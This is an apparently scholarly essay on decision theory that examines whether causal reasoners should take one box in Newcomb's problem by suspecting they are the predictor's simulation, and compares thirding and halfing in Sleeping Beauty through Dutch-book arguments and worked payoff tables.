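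If the model sees different writing on the wall, Elga's principle does not strictly apply, because the two states do not feel exactly alike. But they need not feel exactly alike for you to be unsure which one you are in. Neal points out that Sleeping Beauty's awakenings would never be exactly alike either, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Seeing the fly go up does not tell her the day, because she does not know which way it goes on which day. Likewise, if your wall reads "Room 7" and the model's reads "Room 12", you cannot use the number to work out whether you are the model unless you know which number the predictor gave to which room.

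### Behaving in the same way

Under the most permissive criterion, you could be anything that behaves as you do. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a behaviourist criterion of this kind in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, an October 2017 blog post. The "bridges" are links between a reasoner's own point of view and the physical world. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains that the leading formal models of learning do not allow a reasoner to treat its own computations as processes in the world. *Naturalized induction* describes this as a problem for both causal and evidential decision theory. In the causal case, an agent has to know which event in the world is its act before it can work out what the act would cause.

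Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that even if a predictor does not literally simulate you, perhaps you should think that you might be an entity in its mind. Their reason is that whether you identify with something might depend only on its behavioural or functional properties. If you believe that the prediction will match your act exactly, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of you. Their formal framework leaves out what each instance observes, so it treats exact copies the same as "decision theoretic copies", which act as the agent does in all relevant situations but may see different things.

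The behaviour criterion lets in everything that the other two exclude or leave in doubt:

| The predictor's model | Same experience | Same evidence | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table | No | No | Yes |
| A model that reaches your choice by different reasoning | Not if its thoughts feel different | Yes, unless you know how its reasoning differs | Yes |
| A model that sees different writing on the wall | Nearly | Yes, unless you know which writing is the model's | Yes, if the writing does not affect the choice |

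This means the simulation argument doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, and it also covers a proof about source code, though it would have to be extended to handle predictions that match your act only imperfectly. But it may apply too widely. In Nozick's example, a man wonders whether he has inherited a fatal gene that also produces a bent for scholarship. Suppose he is certain that he will choose an academic career if and only if he has the gene. If matching behaviour were enough, he should give some credence to *being* the gene, and choose baseball to avoid making himself ill. Causal decision theory is meant to avoid this kind of reasoning.

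A defender could require that whatever matches your choice also respond to the decision as you would. If the prizes changed, its output would have to change whenever your choice did. A long enough lookup table passes this test, as does a method that derives your choice from your source code. The gene fails because it stays the same whatever the careers pay.

Even with that repair, the criterion requires you to give some credence to being an entry in a table, although a table entry has no thoughts and you evidently do. One could treat this "credence" as a decision-making device rather than an ordinary belief, but then a causal theorist has less reason to accept it. Dr. Evil's doubt about who he is seems reasonable whatever one thinks about decision theory, but few people would wonder whether they were a table entry unless they already wanted a reason to take one box.

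### Evidence that you are real

Predictors have a good reason to keep their simulations from learning that they are simulations. Suppose the simulation's wall reads "simulation" and yours reads "real". If the simulation is a causal reasoner that wants you to be rich, it takes one box, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in your opaque box. You read your wall, see that you can no longer affect the contents, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The predictor wrongly forecast that you would take one box, and it will make the same mistake about every such reasoner it treats this way. If its predictions have been 99 per cent accurate, at most one in a hundred of its participants can have been such reasoners treated this way.

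So a predictor's accurate record is some evidence that you cannot tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. The evidence is weaker if most participants ignore the writing on the walls, because even a badly disguised simulation can predict someone who takes one box whatever the writing says.

The predictor could write "real" on the wall in both the real room and the simulated one. A causal reasoner who knows this learns nothing from the writing, keeps a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, and takes one box. If the reasoner instead believes the writing, both it and its simulation take both boxes, and the real reasoner leaves with $1,000.

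Other clues might be harder to fake. Suppose a detail is always present in the real room but appears in only one in *k* simulated rooms. If your credence in being the simulation started at 1/2, seeing the detail should lower it to 1/(*k* + 1). With the usual prizes, you should switch to taking both boxes only if *k* is above 1,000. If a clue makes you 99 per cent sure that you are real, you should therefore still take one box, but you should take both if the transparent box holds $500,000. With conclusive evidence of being real, a causal reasoner no longer has a reason to take only one box, even if the predictor has never been wrong.

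A clue that strong would let causal reasoners beat the predictor, because their simulations would nearly always miss it and take one box. If many earlier participants looked for clues and the predictor still predicted their choices correctly, the clues probably do not work. Neal distinguishes errors in the predictor's simulation from errors by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after a faithful simulation. Even frequent errors by the assistant would give you no reason to think that you in particular could beat the game. But if the simulation fails whenever a participant thinks of a certain argument, someone who has just thought of that argument should not rely on the predictor's overall record.

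## Whose payoff the simulated copy cares about

Suspecting that you are the simulation gives you no reason to take one box unless the simulation would want the real chooser to have the money. An accurate simulation would express its desires in the same words as you, but by "me" it would mean itself. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrates this with two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things despite sharing a creed.

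Your desire for money could be any of the following:

- You are *indexically selfish* if you want money only for this very instance of you.
- You may want money only for the original, the flesh-and-blood person whom the predictor scanned, whether or not that is you.
- You are *copy-altruistic* if you want money for your copies as well as for yourself. You might care about the total they receive or about the average.
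- You may have an impersonal goal, such as a well-funded charity, and not mind who pays for it.

If you are the original, you might never notice whether you care about "me" or "the original", because they are then the same person. Whether you care about the total or the average payoff makes no difference when there is exactly one simulation, since the average is then always half the total. It can matter when the number of copies depends on something unknown, such as a coin toss. Agents with an impersonal goal share it with all their copies without having to care about any of them.

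### A simulation with nothing to gain

Suppose you are indexically selfish and know that the predictor will shut the simulation down as soon as it chooses. You think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and you are 99 per cent confident that the other one takes both boxes. If you are the simulation, you get nothing whatever you do. If you are real, one-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Averaged over the two possibilities, one-boxing is worth $5,000 and two-boxing $5,500, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes.

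Other probabilities lead to the same choice. If *p* is your credence in being the simulation, one-boxing changes your expected payoff by *p* × $0 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is negative for every *p* below 1. Even at *p* = 0.999, you expect to lose a dollar. As Neal accepts, a causal reasoner with these preferences should choose as if it were certain of being real. The simulation reasons in the same way, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the real chooser gets $1,000.

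An equally selfish evidential reasoner still takes one box, because its choice to do so is evidence that the other chooser does too. This holds whether or not the simulation cares about anyone.

Before the scan, however, the selfish causal reasoner would want any simulation of itself to take one box, because the real chooser will be its own future self. If it could change its preferences before the scan is made, it would have an ordinary causal reason to become someone whose simulation cares about the original. The post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* similarly suggests that anyone designing such an agent would want to build this concern into it. But a simulation that lacks the concern has nothing to gain by acquiring it.

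### How much concern is enough

The simulation need not care about the real chooser as much as about itself. Let *w* be the value you would place, if you were the simulation, on a dollar for the real chooser, compared with a dollar for yourself if you were real. One-boxing is then better when

*p* × *w* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

At *p* = 1/2, any *w* above 0.001 is enough. Someone with a *w* of 0.001 would be just willing to give up $1,000 so that their near-duplicate could have $1,000,000, and many people might do that for a stranger. If your credence in being the simulation is only one per cent, *w* has to be about 0.1. If *p* is 1/2 but the transparent box holds $500,000, *w* has to be above 1/2, and few people care that much about anyone outside their family. So the usual prizes make the simulation argument look less dependent on concern for others than it is.

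### Twins who care about each other

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, concern for the other player plays a different role. Suppose someone copies you perfectly and puts you and your copy in separate rooms. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Neither choice affects the other, and nobody runs a simulation to decide anything.

If you are indexically selfish, being unsure whether you are the original or the copy gives you no causal reason to cooperate. Keeping the money leaves you $1,000 better off either way, so a causal reasoner defects. Some opponents of causal decision theory consider this the clearest case against it. If the twins are deterministic programs with identical inputs, they are certain to choose alike, so they end up with $1,000 each when they could have had $1,000,000 each.

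If you give weight *w* to your twin's money, you should send the $1,000,000 whenever *w* is above 0.001. This is true even if you know exactly which twin you are, because you are giving up $1,000 to make someone else much richer, as you might for a friend who is nothing like you. Your reason to send the money therefore comes from your concern for your twin, not from uncertainty about which twin you are.

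The one exception is when both twins care only about the original's money. A twin that knows it is the original then keeps the $1,000, and a twin that knows it is the copy sends the $1,000,000. A twin that thinks it is equally likely to be either should send the $1,000,000, because the original's expected gain is $499,500 more than if the twin kept the $1,000. This is the simulation argument with the copy in place of the simulation.

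The table shows how much a causal reasoner expects to gain by cooperating. Cooperating means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and sending the $1,000,000 in the twin case. In cases where the reasoner is unsure who it is, it assigns each possibility a credence of 1/2.

| What the reasoner cares about | Newcomb's problem, unsure | Twin case, unsure | Twin case, knows it is the original | Twin case, knows it is the copy |
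|---|---|---|---|---|
| This instance only | −$500 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The original only | +$499,500 | +$499,500 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| The total for both copies | +$499,500 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 |
| A charity that gets all the money | +$499,500 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 |

One could object that twins who care this much about each other are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting isn't better for them. In Neal's version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each choose between paying the other $1,000,000 and paying herself $1,000. Neal allows that Alice might like Sue to have the million, as long as she cares more about her own extra $1,000. Alice then still has a causal reason to defect.

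Changing the amounts can restore the dilemma for any twins who care less about each other than about themselves. Suppose each twin values the other's money at half the value of its own (*w* = 1/2), and each can send $1,500 or keep $1,000. Sending is worth only $750 to the sender, so both keep, although each would prefer that both send. Concern for one's copies therefore removes some dilemmas but doesn't give a causal reasoner a general reason to cooperate in the rest.

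The formal framework of Cooper and colleagues assumes that the real agent and its simulation care about the same payoff. It assigns one utility to each final outcome, and the agent evaluates its act by that utility whether it is real or simulated. An indexically selfish simulation, which cares only about its own payoff, would rank the outcomes differently from the real agent. It therefore doesn't fit the framework, and results proved there don't show that it would help.

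### Whether the simulation could be indifferent

Neal thinks it would be "bizarre" for a simulation to have no sympathy for the real chooser, since the two have nearly the same thoughts and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the real chooser. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that "who I am changes minute by minute", so someone who cared only about "me", and not about similar people, would not care about their own future self. Decisions affect only the future, so this selfishness would give them no reason to do anything.

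This is a good objection to caring only about the present moment, but selfish people usually care about whoever they will later become. The simulation and the real chooser both continue the life of the person the predictor scanned, but neither continues the other's, so they are more like siblings than like earlier and later stages of one person. A simulation could coherently care about its own short future and not about the real chooser's.

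Neal's view is more plausible if what matters to you is that someone will have your memories and character. If doctors told you that you were about to forget the last hour, you would still care what happened to you afterwards. A simulation might see the real chooser similarly, as someone who will have all its memories except those formed since the scan. But this would be little comfort to a simulation that wants its own stream of experience to continue.

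Even if indifference is strange, decision theorists normally take an agent's preferences as given and ask how it should act on them. An indexically selfish simulation has made no mistake about the boxes, the probabilities or the effects of its choice. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem says that participants care only about how much money they get themselves, not about what other participants receive. Since he treats the simulation and the real chooser as two people making two decisions, he has to make an exception for the simulation to care about the real chooser's payoff.

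The simulation argument therefore won't satisfy critics who think that selfish people should take one box as well.

A predictor could get around the problem by letting the simulation run on after the choice and enjoy a reward for taking one box. If the reward is worth *r* dollars to a selfish simulation, a causal reasoner takes one box when *p* × *r* is more than (1 − *p*) × $1,000. At *p* = 1/2, a reward worth slightly more than $1,000 is enough. Elga's Dr. Evil has this kind of selfish reason to surrender.

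The reward motivates you only if you expect it when you choose. A predictor that wants only to forecast your choice accurately doesn't need to offer a reward, because it can predict selfish two-boxers without one and then shut their simulations down. A trading partner that benefits from your cooperation has more reason to reward you, although partners with different values raise further problems.

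### How preferences change the price of a bet

Armstrong argues that preferences about copies affect even simple bets. In his version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £*x* each time, she loses £*x* once on heads and gains £(1 − *x*) twice on tails.

If Beauty wants to raise money for a cause, the expected total from buying the coupons, calculated on Sunday, is ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should pay up to £2/3 for each. If she instead regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as separate people and cares about their average winnings, the expected value is ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and she should pay only up to £1/2. The two prices look like the bets of a thirder and a halfer, but she used only the coin's probability to calculate both.

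Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong considers a variant in which a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, if a coin lands heads, and both if it lands tails. A "physically selfish" Beauty doesn't care about a world that contains only Snow White, but a "psychologically selfish" Beauty does, because Snow White has her mind. If both people exist, either kind of Beauty cares only about herself.

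| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying if heads | Value of buying if tails | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impersonal cause | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| The copies' total winnings | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| The copies' average winnings | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | −*x* if she exists, otherwise 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

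The price can also depend on people who have nothing to do with the experiment. If Beauty cares about average winnings across her copies and ten other people, she should pay up to about 65p. As the number of other people grows, the price approaches £2/3.

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that people can commit their future selves to a choice if those selves will remember the commitment and share their preferences. The second is that it doesn't matter how a decision problem came about, which lets him treat newly created people as if an earlier Beauty had made a commitment for them. The third, which he needs only for selfish agents, is that agents should make the same choice in any two problems with the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs for each agent. Since identical copies cannot choose differently from each other, the only possible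 combinations here are that everyone buys or nobody does. Armstrong concedes that a causal theorist could object to this principle because it "seems to implicitly lock in an evidential decision theory".

Beluga's post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* objected to an earlier version of the theory in which selfish agents would pay only up to 1/2. Beluga imagines two cells, each with a gnome who will adopt the goals of anyone who appears there. A person is certain to appear in a given gnome's cell if the coin lands tails, and has a 1/2 chance of appearing there if it lands heads. A gnome who sees a person should therefore have credence 2/3 in tails and advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3. This is ordinary probability theory, because the gnome knows who it is.

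Beluga's argument supports the price for physically selfish people, because a gnome in an empty cell has nobody to care about. It is weaker for psychologically selfish people, who care about a lone person whichever cell that person is in.

### Whether preferences can replace probabilities

Armstrong concludes that probabilities are the wrong tool for these problems, partly because the usual ways of justifying a probability don't settle which one Beauty should use. If she always guesses tails, she is right at two-thirds of her awakenings but in only half of the experiments. Betting arguments against either credence make assumptions about how much each copy values the others' winnings. Her choices don't settle it either, because a causal reasoner who uses thirding generally makes the same choices as an evidential reasoner who uses halfing.

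But preferences affect ordinary bets too. Suppose you guess how a fair coin landed. You get $100 if you correctly guess heads, and two strangers get $100 each if you correctly guess tails. Your best guess depends on how much you care about the strangers, but the probability of heads is still 1/2. So the fact that Beauty's price varies with her preferences doesn't show that she has no correct credence. The post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) also points out that rules such as thirding and halfing are about what to believe given what one observes. Someone may want to know how likely humanity is to die out, given their place in the order of human births, without a bet to make.

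Armstrong's own theory, *anthropic decision theory*, tells agents to look for self-confirming linkings. A *linking* is a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. In Newcomb's problem, "we will both take the same number of boxes" is such a linking. If the simulation and the real chooser both accept it, they can compare the real chooser getting $1,000,000 if both take one box with getting $1,000 if both take two. They both take one box, even if they are selfish.

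This is not causal reasoning, and Armstrong says causal reasoners will not cooperate in such cases. He imagines a magical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal reasoner already facing the decision would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor of the agents would want them all to take it.

Armstrong can avoid asking how likely you are to be the simulation because he evaluates the simulation's choice and the real chooser's choice together. A causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem has to evaluate its own choice separately, and the effects of that choice depend on whether the reasoner is the simulation or the real chooser. The reasoner therefore needs to know how likely it is to be the simulation, even if it cares only about the real chooser's money.

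## How belief should be divided among copies

Thirding and halfing give the same probabilities when you know that the predictor runs exactly one simulation of you, but different ones when the number of copies depends on something you don't know. A causal reasoner then has to choose between thirding and halfing, and the choice can determine whether it takes one box or two.

### A predictor that flips a coin

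Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that flips a fair coin to decide whether to simulate you. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. You know this procedure but not how the coin landed. The predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, whichever choice you make.

Cooper and colleagues calculate that your credence in being the simulation should be 1/3 by thirding and 1/4 by halfing. With the usual prizes, a causal reasoner takes one box under either rule. The rules lead to different choices only when the prizes are closer in value. The thresholds and tables below are original to this report.

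Let the transparent box hold *T*, and let the opaque box hold *M* if the predictor fills it. Suppose the real chooser and the simulation both want the real chooser to get as much money as possible.

Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth *M*/2 if the coin lands heads and *M* if it lands tails, an average of 3*M*/4. Two-boxing is worth *M*/2 + *T* on heads and *T* on tails, an average of *M*/4 + *T*. One-boxing is therefore the ex ante optimal policy when *M* is more than 2*T*.

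A causal reasoner might be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the simulation after tails. One-boxing gains *M* if the reasoner is the simulation and costs *T* if the reasoner is real. A thirder assigns each position a credence of 1/3, so the expected gain is *M*/3 − 2*T*/3, which is positive when *M* is more than 2*T*. A halfer assigns 1/2 to the first position and 1/4 to each of the others, so the expected gain is *M*/4 − 3*T*/4, which is positive when *M* is more than 3*T*.

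An evidential reasoner assumes that if the coin landed tails, the other chooser makes the same choice it does. One-boxing is then worth *M* − *T* more than two-boxing on tails, and *T* less on heads. A halfer gives each result credence 1/2, so the expected gain from one-boxing is *M*/2 − *T*, and the threshold is 2*T* again. A thirder gives tails credence 2/3, so the expected gain is 2*M*/3 − *T*, and the threshold falls to 1.5*T*. The evidential thirder counts the copies twice, first by giving tails extra credence because it contains two choosers, and again by crediting its own choice with what both of them do.

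The table shows the expected gain from taking one box when *T* is $1,000.

| | Takes one box if | *M* = $2,500 | *M* = $1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advance policy | *M* > 2*T* | One box (+$250) | Two boxes (−$150) |
| Causal, thirding | *M* > 2*T* | One box (+$167) | Two boxes (−$100) |
| Causal, halfing | *M* > 3*T* | Two boxes (−$125) | Two boxes (−$325) |
| Evidential, halfing | *M* > 2*T* | One box (+$250) | Two boxes (−$150) |
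| Evidential, thirding | *M* > 1.5*T* | One box (+$667) | One box (+$133) |

The causal halfer chooses wrongly at $2,500, where it averages $1,625 instead of a possible $1,875. The evidential thirder chooses wrongly at $1,700, where it averages $1,275 instead of a possible $1,425. The causal thirder's gains always have the same sign as those of the best policy, but are two-thirds as large. They are smaller because a policy governs one and a half choices on average, and the causal thirder values only one of them.

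### Simulations that change nothing

Suppose that on tails the predictor runs *n* simulations instead of one, picks one at random, and acts on that simulation's choice. Under any given policy, the real chooser finds a full box exactly as often as before, so one-boxing is still the best policy when *M* is more than 2*T*.

The causal thirder also reaches the same verdict as before. It now has *n* + 2 possible positions, each with credence 1/(*n* + 2). In two of them it is real, and one-boxing costs *T*. In the other *n* it is a simulation whose choice has a 1/*n* chance of counting, so one-boxing is worth *M*/*n*. The expected gain is (*M* − 2*T*)/(*n* + 2), which is positive, as before, when *M* > 2*T*.

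The causal halfer keeps a credence of 1/2 in being the real chooser after heads, however many simulations there are, and divides the other half equally among *n* + 1 positions. Its credence in being the one simulation that counts is therefore 1/(2*n* + 2). Setting the expected gain to zero gives a threshold of (*n* + 2)*T*.

| Simulations on tails | Causal, thirding | Causal, halfing | Evidential, halfing | Evidential, thirding |
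|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*T* | 3*T* | 2*T* | 1.5*T* |
| 9 | 2*T* | 11*T* | 2*T* | 1.1*T* |
| 999 | 2*T* | 1,001*T* | 2*T* | 1.001*T* |

With 999 simulations, the causal halfer takes both boxes even when they hold Newcomb's original prizes, where *M* is 1,000 times *T*.

Ignored simulations on heads have the opposite effect, making the causal halfer more willing to take one box. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation on tails, as in the original case, and also runs one on heads but ignores its output. There are then two choosers whichever way the coin lands, so halfing and thirding agree, and the causal halfer's threshold falls from 3*T* to 2*T*. With three ignored simulations on heads, the threshold falls to 1.5*T*, and the causal halfer takes one box in some cases where it should take two. A predictor could therefore influence a causal halfer's choice by running simulations whose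 output it ignores.

This is a serious problem for combining the simulation argument with halfing, because a chooser will rarely know how many simulations a predictor runs. Cooper and colleagues point out that anything a predictor can do with some number of simulations, it can also do with one more by ignoring the extra one. They prove that the policies a causal thirder can stick to are the same in every such model.

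With 999 simulations on tails, a thirder is almost certain that a fair coin landed tails, which many halfers find absurd. But this doesn't harm the thirder's choice of boxes, because nearly all the extra confidence is in being a simulation whose choice almost certainly won't count.

### Bets that exploit Beauty

Philosophers had found the same pattern earlier by asking which versions of Sleeping Beauty a bookmaker could exploit. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together are certain to lose them money. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock proposed one against halfers. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 if the coin landed heads. A halfer considers all these prices fair and would want to buy at a tiny discount.

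| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's ticket | None sold | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A causal thirder avoids the trap because she thinks a ticket offered on waking is worth only a third of $20, or about $6.67.

The argument is fair only if the bookmaker does not rely on Beauty's ignorance of the terms. If he sold the second kind of ticket only on Tuesdays, for instance, he would be exploiting his knowledge of the day. Hitchcock's solution was to have the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss, so that he has to make the same offer every time.

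Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains why Joseph Halpern's Dutch book against thirders fails this test. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she is supposed to accept a second bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. Together, the bets would lose her $5 either way. But if she knows that the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses. If he offers the bet on both Monday and Tuesday, she wins $10 twice on tails and ends up $5 ahead.

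Hitchcock's own argument works only if Beauty is a causal reasoner, a gap that Frank Arntzenius had spotted in 2002. An evidential halfer who buys a ticket on waking takes this as evidence that she buys one at every awakening. She therefore expects to gain $10 if the coin landed heads and to lose $20 if it landed tails. With a credence of 1/2 in each, her expected loss is $5, so she refuses.

Briggs then constructed a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet in which she wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On each awakening, the bookmaker offers her another, in which she loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder expects to win the $5 twice if the coin landed tails, so she values the offer at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0 and accepts it for a small extra payment. She then loses about $5 however the coin lands. Her mistake is the same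 double counting that makes an evidential thirder take one box too readily from the coin-flipping predictor.

### Two safe combinations

Briggs proved in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books of this kind. Suppose a bet pays *X* each time Beauty accepts it in a certain possible world, she wakes *N* times in that world, and the world's probability, judged from outside, is *P*. Both the causal thirder and the evidential halfer accept the bet when the sum of *N* × *P* × *X* over all the worlds is positive. The causal thirder counts *N* in her credence, because she gives more credence to worlds where she wakes more often. The evidential halfer counts it in the payoff, because she expects to win or lose *X* at every awakening. The causal halfer leaves *N* out, and the evidential thirder counts it in both her credence and the payoff.

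To show that betting this way is safe, Briggs compares Beauty with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each world, for stakes multiplied by the expected number of awakenings. Paul Teller had proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against such an agent if it updates its probabilities in the standard way. If a bookmaker could be sure of beating Beauty, he could also be sure of beating the imaginary agent, which is impossible.

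Briggs's second argument is about accuracy instead of money. The *Brier score* measures how wrong a credence is by squaring its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If Beauty's credence in heads is *h*, her score at each awakening is (1 − *h*)² if the coin landed heads and *h*² if it landed tails. Adding her scores across awakenings gives an expected total of ½(1 − *h*)² + ½ × 2*h*², which is smallest at *h* = 1/3. Averaging the scores within each world instead gives ½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*², which is smallest at *h* = 1/2.

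Briggs argues that causal reasoners should care about their total error across awakenings. Being wrong on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to be wrong on Tuesday, so each awakening's error should count separately and equally. For an evidential reasoner, being wrong now is conclusive evidence of being equally wrong at the other awakening, so using the total would penalise the same error twice. The argument is less independent of the betting results than it looks, since a halfer who reasons causally could deny that more awakenings make accuracy about tails more important.

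In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study the two combinations as alternatives to ex ante optimality in games whose only player forgets what has already happened.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem and that thirders, rather than halfers, are exposed to a Dutch book. In Zhang's view, thirders confuse how much an outcome matters with how likely it is. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of your long-run winnings come from heads, but the probability of heads is still 1/2. An evidential halfer can say the same about the coin-flipping predictor, since tails matters more to her without being more likely, but a causal halfer can't, because she doesn't count what the other copy does as a result of her own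 choice. So if Zhang is right, the simulation argument no longer works for the causal reasoners it was meant to persuade.

### Choices that depend on one another

Briggs's proof covers bets that pay the same amount at every awakening in a given world. It doesn't cover the coin-flipping predictor, because after tails the simulation's choice is worth *M* and the real chooser's costs *T*. A result in Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) does cover it. Conitzer calls a problem *additive* if the amount each choice adds to the total payoff doesn't depend on the other choices, and if no choice affects how often Beauty wakes or what she sees later. In additive problems, a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante expected payoff.

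An awakening's contribution to a policy's ex ante value is the probability of the coin toss result that leads to it, multiplied by what Beauty's choice there adds to the payoff. A thirder's credence in each awakening is proportional to that probability, so when she picks the act with the best expected effect at this awakening, she also picks the one that adds most to the policy's value. A halfer divides the probability by the number of indistinguishable awakenings that follow that result, so she underweights awakenings that have many others like them.

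Conitzer gives an example of the halfer's mistake. Each time Beauty wakes, she presses Left or Right. Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. A causal halfer compares 1/2 × $3 with 1/2 × $2 and presses Left, which earns her $1.50 on average over the whole experiment. Pressing Right would earn $2 on average, because she would collect the $2 twice on tails. If Left pays $5 instead, it becomes the better policy, at $2.50 on average, but an evidential thirder still presses Right because she values Left at 1/3 × $5 and Right at 2/3 × $4.

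The coin-flipping predictor is additive because the real chooser's act and the simulation's act affect the final sum independently. Neal's predictor that follows the majority of three simulations is not additive, because each simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree.

Causal thirders can do badly when choices interact, and James Shaw designed a game in 2013 to show this. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and four times if it lands tails. On heads, pressing Left pays $400 and pressing Right pays $200. On tails, she gets $200 if she presses Right every day, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right on at least one later day. Otherwise she gets $100. She may not randomise, and she is confident that she makes the same choice at all her other awakenings.

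Suppose Beauty is a causal thirder who expects to press Left at her other awakenings. She reasons that pressing Right now has a 3/5 chance of gaining $100, because today may be a later day after tails, and a 1/5 chance of costing $200, for an expected net gain of $20. The expected gain is also $20 if she expects to press Right at the others. She therefore always presses Right and gets $200, although always pressing Left would have averaged $250. Shaw concluded that halfers, not thirders, get the game right.

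Conitzer replies that the trouble has nothing to do with thirding, and shows this with a game that involves no coin at all. Beauty wakes exactly three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Whether her other two choices are both Left or both Right, pressing Right now gains $100. So a causal reasoner always presses Right and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have paid $200. Halfers and thirders agree about every credence in this game, so neither rule can be to blame. An evidential reasoner presses Left. (The ban on chance also matters. If Beauty could press Right with a probability of about 15 per cent each time, she would average about $221, more than either fixed choice earns.)

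Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99 per cent, Beauty plays the game just described. Otherwise, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. With the correct credences, a causal reasoner still presses Right and averages $99. If she swapped the two probabilities by mistake, she would press Left and average $201. The swapped credences would still be wrong, so higher earnings are not in general a sign of better beliefs.

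Conitzer restricts the result to additive problems for this reason, and doesn't claim that it settles the dispute even there. A halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should go by her present beliefs and need not care which policy looked best on Sunday. Conitzer also suggests a more direct way to infer beliefs from choices, using a "myopic" Beauty who receives chocolate straight after each choice and cares about nothing later, so she has no need to coordinate with her other awakenings. But in Newcomb's problem, a simulation with such preferences would have no reason to take one box, so this test can't establish what the simulation argument requires.

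### Copies that see different things

So far, the copies have all had the same evidence. Suppose instead that the coin-flipping predictor hangs a sheet of paper in the real room, red or blue with equal probability. If it runs a simulation, the simulated room gets the other colour. You see a red sheet. This is no evidence about how the predictor's coin landed, since you were just as likely to see red either way.

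But the coloured paper changes what a halfer believes. A red sheet rules out the world where the coin landed heads and the real room is blue, because nobody sees red there. Three equally likely worlds remain: heads with a red real room, tails with a red real room, and tails with a red simulated room. Each contains only one chooser who sees red, so the halfer's credence in being the simulation rises from 1/4 to 1/3. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $2,500 in the other, a causal halfer takes both boxes if the walls are bare and one box if they have coloured paper on them. A causal thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 in both cases.

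The idea comes from Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", in which Beauty sees a different colour of paper each day. Briggs takes the case as a reason to prefer thirding, whichever decision theory is true, because an irrelevant detail shouldn't change one's credence in heads. Beauty could cause the change herself by tossing a coin ten times whenever she wakes, since the sequences on the two days would almost certainly differ. An inexact simulation will likewise nearly always differ from the real chooser in some such detail, so in practice a causal halfer would often choose as a thirder does.

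John Pittard objects to this change and suggests that halfers should find another version of their rule. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that would avoid the change. This version treats your awakening as if it had been picked at random from all the awakenings in your world. When tails produces one red awakening and one blue one, seeing red is half as likely on tails as on heads with red paper, so the credence in heads stays at 1/2. A causal reasoner who follows this rule is at least consistent, but still misses the best policy because they need *M* to be more than 3*T* with or without the paper.

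The coloured paper causes more trouble for evidential reasoners. The red and blue rooms present the same problem, so choosing one box in a red room is strong evidence that you would in a blue one. An evidential reasoner who uses the ordinary halfing rule now has credence 2/3 in tails and still counts both choices. Its threshold therefore falls to 1.5*T*, and it does as badly as the evidential thirder, wrongly taking one box at *M* = $1,700.

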